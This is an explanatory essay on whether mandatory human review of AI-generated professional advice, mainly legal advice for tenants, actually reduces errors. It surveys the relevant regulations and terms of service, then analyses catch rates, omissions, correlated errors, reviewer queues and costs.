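# Limits of human review as a safeguard for AI-generated professional advice

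## What professional review of AI advice is and who requires it

In human-in-the-loop review, a qualified person must approve or correct each output of an AI system before anyone uses it or sends it on. For legal, medical and financial advice, the reviewer is usually a licensed professional. A law, a professional rule, a regulator's condition or a supplier's terms may require the review. For example, a tenant in New York might receive a notice of petition, the court paper that opens an eviction case over unpaid rent, and upload it to an online service to ask what to do. A language model drafts an answer within seconds, but the service holds the draft until a lawyer has read it, corrected it where necessary and released it.

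Lawyers also review AI output when they use it in their own practice, and discussions of "human review" often fail to distinguish this from reviewing replies for an online service. An attorney who already represents the tenant might have a model draft the formal answer to the petition, check the draft, then sign and file it. That attorney has met the client, holds the file, chose the tool, and can discard its draft at any point and do the work without AI. The online service cannot send anything without a lawyer, but its lawyer sees a question and a proposed reply, perhaps one pair among dozens in a queue, and may never speak to the person who asked. Professional rules mostly address lawyers who check drafts in their own work, while AI companies' terms and the laws on unauthorised practice apply mainly to services that answer the public.

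### What a reviewer has to find

An error of commission is something wrong in the output. For example, the draft might tell the tenant that the landlord may change the locks once the time to respond has run out. In New York a landlord first needs a court judgment and a warrant of eviction, and a reviewer who doubts the sentence can look up the law. Hallucinations, invented content that a model presents as fact, are also errors of commission. The familiar legal example is a citation to a case that does not exist. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on AI in legal work, gives misquoted sources and misstated holdings as further examples.

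An error of omission is the absence of something the output should include. The same draft might correctly explain that a landlord's failure to repair the heating can be a defence to a claim for rent, but leave out that the tenant has ten days from service to answer the petition. A reviewer could check every sentence and find no mistake, and the tenant could still miss the deadline and lose by default. In court papers, the missing item is often a controlling decision. Williams cites a New York judge who named "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring binding rulings of the state's Appellate Division, as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

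### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model conduct rules most states have adopted in some form, issued Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion on generative AI, in July 2024. Under the opinion, the "appropriate amount of independent verification or review" depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. For example, a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise need not necessarily read them all if the lawyer has compared the tool's summaries with the originals for a smaller batch and found them accurate. This is close to sampling, which means reviewing only a chosen share of outputs.

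The opinion's weak point is that it assumes lawyers have evidence about how AI tools fail. Williams argues that lawyers cannot decide how much to check a tool's work without knowing how often it fails, how serious the errors are and how easily they can be detected, and that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools fail at single points in time. Williams notes that even the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA) concedes that lawyers have no independent research or benchmarks to consult. A small firm that takes the opinion seriously must therefore run its own tests or review everything the tool produces.

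New York's courts added a rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a statewide policy that lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers, subject to the existing duties of anyone who submits a paper, and should not have to disclose it. The review requirement appears only in an appendix, as a model rule that each court may adopt. Where a court adopts it, anyone who has used AI must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material, and the signature on the paper certifies that this review took place.

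The text of the order does not support applying this duty to every attorney who uses AI in the state's courts, although a 2 June notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026), issued the day after Part 161 took effect, describes it that way. The practical difference is smaller than it looks because older rules already make signers answerable for frivolous arguments and false statements of material fact. The model rule also covers litigants without lawyers, so the reviewer may have no legal training. Its certificate covers only invented material, so a brief that cites real cases but misses the controlling one would pass, although the lawyer who signed it might breach other duties.

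The court system is stricter with its own staff. Williams reports that its interim policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research by judges and court employees. Some legislators also want stricter rules for lawyers. NYSBA's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a bill, A.8546, that would require a separate affidavit with any AI-assisted filing. The affidavit would disclose the use of AI and certify that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the generated content.

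In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) relies on duties that predate AI. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal, and issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on 17 August 2026. Solicitors must be sure that each case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument. They remain accountable for all their work and advice, however they prepared it, and cannot use reliance on AI output as a defence. Those who disregard the notice risk disciplinary action. The notice adds no fixed approval step, because the SRA sets outcomes and lets firms choose the method, asking for a "proportionate, risk-based approach".

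The rules for solicitors are also weaker on omissions. The SRA's code requires solicitors to draw the court's attention to relevant cases "of which you are aware", which does not cover a case that neither the AI nor the solicitor found. Only the general duty of competence could cover that.

The SRA's supervision guidance covers the supervision of people as well as AI. The SRA revised it in June 2026, after the Court of Appeal ruled in *Mazur* that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks under an authorised person's supervision. Solicitor News' *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling* reports that the guidance now has a passage on AI but, the regulator stressed, adds no new standards. Supervision that exists only on paper is not enough, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur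 ruling* describes two of the worked examples. In one, which the SRA considers could comply, a solicitor oversees paralegals and legal executives through structured workflows, management information, regular meetings and quality checks. As described, this arrangement does not depend on a solicitor approving every document. In the other, which the SRA would not accept, a solicitor with a personal caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months.

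### The EU AI Act and health statutes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which leaves out much professional advice. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override outputs, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. These rules make oversight possible but do not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

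In law, the Act's high-risk list covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, along with similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. It does not cover a law firm's drafting tool or a chatbot that advises tenants. The Act covers more of medicine, because software that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification is high-risk. In finance, the list includes credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

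Some American health statutes are more direct. A 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists to let AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless they review and approve them. California gives health providers an incentive to have messages reviewed. Since January 2025, they must attach a disclaimer to AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical condition unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

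### The terms of AI companies

A service built on a commercial model must also meet the supplier's terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person with authority to change any high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of what the service delivers, and the recipient must be told that AI helped to produce it.

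Under the policy, high-risk legal recommendations include advising individuals on their rights, telling them what to do in a specific matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file. In medicine, it covers diagnosis, treatment, dosage and the interpretation of symptoms or test results. In finance, it covers personalised recommendations among specific investment products and advice on an individual's taxes.

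The tenant's service needs a reviewer under these terms. A page explaining how eviction works in general and a law firm's internal research or drafting don't need one. Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that go entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but has no such waiver for legal advice. None of the listed exclusions mentions a person who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, about their own eviction.

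Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the review requirement to consumer-facing outputs, excluding dealings between businesses. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the current text replaces seven broad categories with eleven named areas. Anthropic may also now act when it suspects a breach, whereas the old wording referred to learning of one. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications.

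OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, forbid building or offering tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies do not define "appropriate involvement", which might mean approving each answer or something much less demanding. A separate clause prohibits automating high-stakes actions, including submissions, in areas such as law and medicine without human review, but does not require the reviewer to hold any qualification.

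Baker Donelson's *OpenAI updates usage policies* quotes the October 2025 wording, which banned the "provision of" such advice. The present clause is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others. Under the present clause, a tenant may ask ChatGPT a legal question without involving a lawyer, but a start-up that offers tenants the same model through its own website must involve one.

### Unauthorised practice of law

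Rules that don't mention AI can still require a service to employ a lawyer. American states have long prohibited people without a licence from practising law. In New York, section 478 of the Judiciary Law prohibits any individual not admitted to the bar from furnishing counsel or rendering legal services, and section 495 places a similar prohibition on corporations. Anyone may publish general information about evictions, but an answer that applies the law to a particular tenant's papers and recommends a step begins to look like a legal service, and a company that provides it without a lawyer risks breaking the law. Hiring a lawyer may not be enough, because section 495 also forbids corporations to furnish attorneys, so the reviewer may have to work through a law firm.

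In England, by contrast, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only a short list of activities to authorised persons, including the conduct of litigation. General legal advice is not on the list, so an AI service could advise an English tenant about an eviction notice without any lawyer. The SRA has also authorised AI-based law firms. The effect of the companies' terms therefore depends on the jurisdiction. OpenAI's clause applies only where advice requires a licence, while Anthropic requires a qualified person everywhere and a licensed one only where local law does.

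*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) describes New York Senate Bill S7263, which would let users sue over unlicensed advice from a chatbot. The bill would bar a chatbot's "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys it, from letting it give a "substantive" response that would be unauthorised practice of law or another licensed profession if a human gave it. Users could sue for actual damages, and for attorneys' fees if the violation was wilful. Proprietors could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Developers that only license the underlying technology to others would be exempt. The bill dates from April 2025 and by early March 2026 had advanced in the state Senate but had not become law.

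Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also heads an AI company, criticized the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). Roberts wrote that the sponsors present it as a measure against impersonation, yet a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer could still incur liability. Courts would have to ask whether its output would break section 478 if the chatbot were a natural person. Roberts also objected that the bill does not separate consumer chatbots from tools that licensed professionals supervise. The second objection matters more for the tenant's service, whose owner could argue that the lawyer who approved the answer gave the advice. On Roberts's account, nothing in the bill guarantees that this argument would succeed.

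### The case for review

A housing lawyer knows how the local court works, which defences judges there accept and which facts tend to decide a case. The lawyer can also learn things the tenant did not think to type, such as how the papers arrived, whether a housing subsidy pays part of the rent, and whether the tenant has already signed a settlement. A good model may ask about some of these too. A reviewer has to contact the tenant to learn anything more, because the draft and the transcript contain only what the model already had about the tenant.

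Another benefit of review is accountability. The SRA points out that AI has no legal personality, so the solicitor remains responsible for the work. The risk of professional discipline or court sanctions gives the reviewer a reason to read carefully.

If the advice is wrong, the client of an English law firm can claim against insurance that the firm must carry, or complain to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order compensation. Most US states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, but a lawyer still owes the client duties that an AI supplier tries to avoid. Disclaimers about legal advice are one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

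A tenant who loses a home because a lawyer approved a bad answer still has someone to sue, so review provides redress even when the lawyer misses the mistake. A service could in principle offer redress without a lawyer reading each answer, if the law let it operate and it accepted liability and carried insurance. But the reviewer's expertise and knowledge of the client protect the tenant only when they lead the reviewer to notice what is wrong or missing. The argument for reading every answer before it goes out therefore depends largely on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects.

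## Why checking an answer cannot catch every error

Reviewers catch errors, but they also change some correct answers to wrong ones, so a high catch rate does not by itself mean that clients receive fewer wrong answers. For example, a lawyer who remembers an old version of a rule might replace a correct deadline with an outdated one. These changes matter more as the AI improves, because more of the answers under review are already correct.

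### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *a* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, the wrong outputs are the errors that the reviewer missed plus the errors that the reviewer introduced:

wrong share after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

Review therefore reduces the number of wrong outputs only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *a*.

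Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer reviews 1,000 draft answers, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the lawyer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and introduces about 10 new ones, so about 30 wrong answers go out instead of 50. If only 1% are wrong, the lawyer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but still introduces about 10, so the number of wrong answers rises from 10 to about 14. At these rates, review reduces the number of wrong answers only if more than about 1.6% of the drafts are wrong. If 1% are wrong, even a lawyer who corrected every error would barely reduce the total, because about 10 new errors would replace the 10 old ones.

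*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a study of language models that revise existing answers, expresses the condition for revision to improve accuracy as a ratio. If 75% of answers are right to begin with, the share of wrong answers corrected must be more than 3 times the share of right answers spoiled. At 95% it must be more than 19 times, and at 99% the same formula gives 99 times. In one test, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. A firm that records only how many drafts its lawyers edit could not tell whether the edits were making the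 drafts more or less accurate.

Human reviewers can do more harm than good by rejecting correct answers. In a deception-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model with about 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every prediction. The result shows that reviewers who are much less accurate than the AI can introduce more errors than they correct. It does not predict how housing lawyers would perform, because they know far more about evictions than most people know about spotting lies.

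A reviewer can also flag an error that then goes uncorrected. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared AI reviewers that could reject an answer and send it back for revision. The reviewer that detected the most errors produced no significant gain in accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Of 18 correct answers sent back, the revising model made three worse and left the other 15 unchanged.

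Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's benchmark of citation checkers, which Williams describes, provides a legal parallel. The checker that found the most errors in legal briefs, 83% of them, flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. A lawyer who deletes everything it flags will remove good authority from the brief, and looking up each flagged case to avoid this takes time.

A reviewer who intervenes only on strong evidence will make fewer wrong changes but miss more errors. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, gives the best compromise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out a version in which the required strength of evidence depends on the odds that an output is correct and on the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake. If 1% of outputs are wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, the reviewer should intervene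 only on a sign that is at least 99 times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong change, the sign needs to be only about 5 times as likely.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models how people take advice from AI, also finds that accepting more of the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. This makes reviewers hard to supervise, because a lawyer who correctly defers to a very accurate system and one who has stopped reading will both approve nearly everything.

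### When some errors are worse than others

The basic formula counts a misspelt street name and a missed court deadline as one error each. Weighting errors by severity can reverse its result. Suppose that 2 of the 10 wrong answers in the 1% example would each cause a tenant to lose their home, and the other 8 are minor. If a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 20, the total harm without review is 48 units.

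Two lawyers who each catch 60% of the errors can leave very different amounts of harm. A lawyer who catches both serious errors and four minor ones leaves 4 units of harm. If the 10 wrong changes are all minor, they bring the total to about 14, so review has prevented most of the harm even though the number of wrong answers has gone up. A lawyer who catches six minor errors but misses both serious ones leaves 42 units, and the wrong changes bring the total to about 52, slightly worse than no review.

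The second lawyer's pattern is plausible because the errors that are easiest to find are not always the most damaging. In the citation benchmark, the software reliably detected invented cases but not misstatements of what real cases had decided. A lawyer who signs a brief citing an invented case can be sanctioned. In a private answer to a tenant, however, an invented case may do less damage than a real one wrongly described as allowing the tenant to withhold rent.

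### Why omissions escape a reader

A lawyer can check a citation by opening a legal database and reading the case, but cannot identify a missing controlling case from the draft alone. Williams argues that finding one requires redoing the work the tool was meant to do, and that reviewing the output therefore cannot, "even in principle", satisfy a duty to find omissions.

Omissions are especially hard to catch in law because the authority of one text depends on others. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that a case may closely match a legal question and still be irrelevant because a later decision overruled or limited it. If the draft cites the older case, a lawyer can easily check for this because legal databases list the later decisions that affect it. If the draft cites neither case, the lawyer has to research the original question to find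 them.

Williams's "even in principle" goes too far, however, because reviewers can compare a draft with what they already know it should contain. A housing lawyer expects any answer about a notice of petition to give the deadline for responding, and may well notice if it is missing.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how much such a list helps when the reviewer is an AI. They made pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single error, and measured how often AI judges gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out.

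Rewording the instructions or taking several votes did not help the judges detect omissions well enough to be useful. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of the two methods that worked this way still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes.

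Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught omissions from clinical notes at about the same rate as objective errors. That finding should apply best to legal tasks with a fixed source, such as checking a contract summary against the contract. It applies less well to advice, where the missing item may be a recent decision the lawyer has never read or a fact nobody asked the tenant about, and the lawyer would not know to look for it.

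Omissions are also hard to count, which makes measured catch rates less reliable. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in notes from three commercial products, found a far lower share. Its verification panel upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Whether something counts as an omission depends largely on what the checker thinks the note should have contained, and lawyers often disagree about what a complete answer requires. A study that counts few omissions as errors will tend to overstate the catch rate for the advice clients receive.

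A lawyer who wants a full check can redo the research, but this loses much of the time the AI saved. The alternatives Williams lists are to decline the task, stop using the tool, restrict it to parts of the work that are easy to verify, or check what can be checked and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer with a queue of tenants' questions will mostly do the last of these.

### What a second reviewer adds

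One response to missed errors is to require a second reviewer. If two lawyers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60% of what the first missed. Together they catch 84%, so 8 of 50 wrong answers would get past them. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second lawyer adds nothing, and 20 of the 50 would get past them.

The second lawyer also makes wrong changes. In the example with 50 errors, if each reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the answers they receive, about 30 wrong answers remain after the first review, 21 after the second and 18 after the third. The number never falls below about 16, because at that point each review introduces as many errors as it removes. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives a similar ceiling for language models that repeatedly correct their own answers. Their accuracy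 approaches 100% only if they never make a correct answer wrong.

Real reviewers fall somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review them. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model several times found nothing new, so the gain came from combining different systems.

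Seven errors escaped all eleven systems that Litvak ranks, and all seven were omissions. One was the deletion of a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. Given the systems' catch rates, practically no error would have escaped all eleven if their misses had been unrelated. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unknown how many would result from pooling the systems' comments. For a legal service, the result suggests that a second lawyer with different experience, or one who lists what the answer needs before seeing the draft, would add more than a second reading by a similar colleague.

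### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake

A lawyer is least likely to correct an AI error that the lawyer would also have made. For example, an AI might rely on a well-known appellate decision that a higher court has since narrowed, and a lawyer who is unaware of the later ruling might rely on it too.

A reviewer's general accuracy can overstate how many AI errors that reviewer will catch, because the reviewer and the AI may get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives a hypothetical medical example in which a clinician working without AI is wrong in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. The clinician is therefore right in more than 90% of all cases but in only 80% of those the model gets wrong.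 Reviewers may catch even fewer errors when the rarity of errors makes them less attentive.

Human and AI errors are likely to overlap somewhat because certain problems are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than would be expected by chance. Language models may also pick up human habits of error from the text they learn from. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases, in which physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another's. This favours having a human check the answer rather than a second model, at least where the human is equally accurate.

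Reviewers can also share more of the AI's errors once they have seen its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but produced no significant gain where it was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted incorrect answers more often than not. In most legal review, the lawyer likewise reads a finished draft before forming a view. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement first, but for a lawyer this would mean doing much of the work twice.

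They also propose that each hospital measure how often clinicians and the model make the same errors on its own cases before adopting the model, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Few organisations could do this. Even if a clinician's and a model's errors were independent, the pair would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. A legal aid office could not assemble that many cases with agreed answers.

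### Williams on procedure in place of evidence

Whether review helps therefore depends on several quantities that hardly anyone has measured for legal AI. Williams, who works at New York's Appellate Division, argues that legal institutions have substituted procedure for evidence. They require training, checklists, written policies and approval steps, which are easy to audit but don't show how often a tool fails or how often lawyers notice.

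In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations even though their firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. Williams argues that the policy did not specify how much checking this tool needed for this task. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI, which Williams considers another procedural substitute. A signed certificate of review has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether the review was any good.

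Williams contrasts checking generated text with electronic discovery, where software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can label a sample by hand and calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted such evidence for more than a decade. Williams doubts that this method would work for generated text, because each document is unique and the right answer is often open to dispute.

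That description fits a one-off appellate brief better than it fits a service that answers thousands of similar questions about eviction. Such a service could have lawyers answer a random sample of questions from scratch and compare their answers with the AI's drafts to estimate the error rate, or it could plant errors in the review queue to estimate the share that reviewers catch. Serious errors might be too rare to measure precisely, but the service would learn whether its overall error rate was nearer 5% or 1%.

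### Green on oversight that legitimises bad systems

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concludes from existing research that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. He argues that requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.

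One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to use them in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. Green replies that if the software was not good enough, the court should have barred judges from using it until it improved.

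Human oversight can also shift blame from an AI system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that are often outside their control.

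An AI company whose terms require a lawyer to approve each answer, and hold that lawyer responsible for its accuracy, has less reason to publish error rates for particular legal tasks. A legal service that uses the AI can tell its users that a lawyer checks everything, but neither the company nor the service has to show that the lawyer has enough time or information to find the mistakes.

Green's evidence mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. A lawyer can look up a statute, so the argument that people cannot oversee AI is weaker for misquoted or invented law than for risk scores, though it still largely applies to omissions. The point about legitimacy applies to any type of system, because it concerns what institutions feel free to do once a human has signed off.

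Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm, rather than simply remove human oversight. Green would let an algorithm make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion if it has proved trustworthy. Too much human involvement could lower the quality of those decisions, Green notes, which agrees with the arithmetic for low error rates.

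### When an imperfect check is worth having

One reply to both authors is that an unreliable safeguard can still be useful. In the first example above, a lawyer who missed 40% of errors and introduced new ones still spared about 20 of every 1,000 clients a wrong answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found that using human ratings where the AI was less confident improved on AI ratings alone by about 3%. The study did not have a person approve every output, so it supports selective human judgement more than universal review.

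Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one of several purposes a human in the loop may serve. They want regulators to decide which role the person is meant to play and then regulate the whole human-machine system. A service that employs a lawyer mainly so that clients have someone to hold liable should not claim without evidence that the lawyer is also an effective check on accuracy.

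A looser version of the reply is that weak review is acceptable as long as the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects that in fields where errors do severe harm, the total number of failures matters as well as the rate. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of documents, errors rise by half. The objection is strong for court filings, where every bad document burdens judges and opponents. It is weaker for advice to tenants, because many of the additional answers go to people who would otherwise get no advice, and some of those answers are right.

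Williams's argument is strongest where nobody knows how often the AI makes errors or how often reviewers catch them. A rule-maker then cannot tell whether mandatory review cuts a service's errors from 50 to 30 or raises them from 10 to 14. Green's argument applies most directly where a regulator or company allows a system to operate only because a human will approve its output, without testing whether that human can find its errors.

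The case for review is stronger than the case against it when errors are common or serious, the reviewer can check the output against something other than the AI, and wrong changes are rare. Looking up every citation in a court filing meets these conditions. A competent lawyer can establish with near certainty whether a case exists and will almost never delete a real one by mistake, so the check removes errors even when very few citations are false. Asking a lawyer to approve a whole answer about an eviction is much harder to justify without measuring how many errors the lawyer removes and adds, and that balance can change with each new model. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the lawyer performs as before, a review requirement that used to reduce errors may start to increase them.

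## What mandatory review costs and how it limits supply

Each reviewed answer costs at least the reviewer's hourly rate multiplied by the time the review takes. This sets a minimum price for the answer, even if the model drafts it for almost nothing.

### The cost of one answer

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2017 study of 40,000 customers of Clio, which makes software for law firms. Clients paid those lawyers an average of $260 an hour. The median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 in 2024. Rates have risen since 2017, so $300 an hour is a conservative estimate for a lawyer who serves ordinary people.

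At $300 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $60. The 12 minutes is an assumption, meant to give a housing lawyer enough time to read a tenant's question and a one-page answer and look up two or three points, but not to research the question again.

A reviewer who checks five answers an hour for 1,500 hours a year can review 7,500 answers. A service with 100,000 requests a month would need 160 such reviewers, at a cost of $72 million a year, and they would have little time for other work. In the Clio study, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day, partly because they also had to find clients, run the office and collect payment. If lawyers had only that much time for review, the service would need more than 450 of them.

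Much of the $60 therefore pays for the way small law firms operate. Curl and colleagues cite the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's argument that large businesses with central billing, marketing and administration could deliver legal services for $30 to $50 an hour. At those rates a 12-minute review would cost $6 to $10. The estimate looks optimistic now, but even twice that price would be far below $60. The cost of mandatory review also depends partly on ownership rules, because most American states restrict who may own or invest in a law firm, so a technology company often cannot simply put 160 lawyers on salary.

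The cost of preventing a wrong answer depends on how many drafts are wrong to begin with. The lawyer in the earlier example corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of correct ones. Reviewing 1,000 drafts costs $60,000. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, about 20 fewer wrong answers go out, at roughly $3,000 each. If 2% are wrong, only about two fewer go out, at roughly $27,000 each. Paying $3,000 to prevent a wrong answer makes sense if the tenant would otherwise have lost their home, but not if the mistake was a misspelt street name.

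### Queues and the pressure on review time

The figure of 160 reviewers assumes that none of them is ever idle. Because requests arrive unevenly, a service that runs so close to full capacity will build up a queue. For a single reviewer, with requests arriving at random and review times that vary widely around their average, the standard formula is:

average wait = review time × *u*/(1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, the average wait before the lawyer starts on an answer is 48 minutes when *u* is 80%, 3.8 hours at 95%, and almost 20 hours at 99%. Waits grow this quickly because a lawyer who is nearly always busy has very little spare time to clear the backlog from a busy morning. A four-hour wait is too long for a tenant whose landlord is changing the locks, though not for one who has ten days to answer a petition.

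If ten lawyers share a queue of answers and each is busy 95% of the time, the average wait falls to about 20 minutes. With 160 lawyers, it is under two minutes. But a lawyer licensed only in New York should not approve advice on Texas law, and a housing lawyer may know little about immigration, so a national service would have many small queues.

Spending less time on each answer shortens the queue without adding staff. If one reviewer who is busy 95% of the time cuts each review from 12 minutes to 10, the average wait drops from 3.8 hours to 38 minutes. For the large service, cutting reviews to six minutes would halve the number of lawyers it needs and save $36 million a year. Managers would see those savings at once, but a missed error might come to light months later in court, or never. A service that halved its review time might still meet OpenAI's loose requirement of "appropriate involvement".

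### The verification-value paradox

A lawyer who uses AI for client work has to compare the time needed to check a draft with the time needed to write one. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible because any gain in efficiency creates "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that the legal profession has "grossly overestimated" that value because it underestimates how much work checking takes.

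*Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary by Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, presents the paradox as a hypothesis and explains the reasoning. Models do not understand whether a statement is true, and they do not reliably show how they reached it. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they have to check all of it. The more important the work they trust to AI, the more a mistake harms the client. Yuvaraj cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

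*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long these tasks take lawyers. It argues that lawyers have always verified memos from juniors and drafts from colleagues, and that editing a mediocre draft is quicker than starting from nothing. A reader replied in the comments that AI creates a new kind of work, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that does not exist. That search should take only a minute or two where a database covers all of a court's decisions.

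The comparison between AI models and junior lawyers has a weakness. A partner can check a trusted junior's work lightly after years of seeing that junior's mistakes, but lawyers rarely build up such experience with an AI model before its developer replaces it.

Whether the paradox holds depends on a simple comparison. AI saves time only if:

prompting + checking + correcting < doing the task without AI

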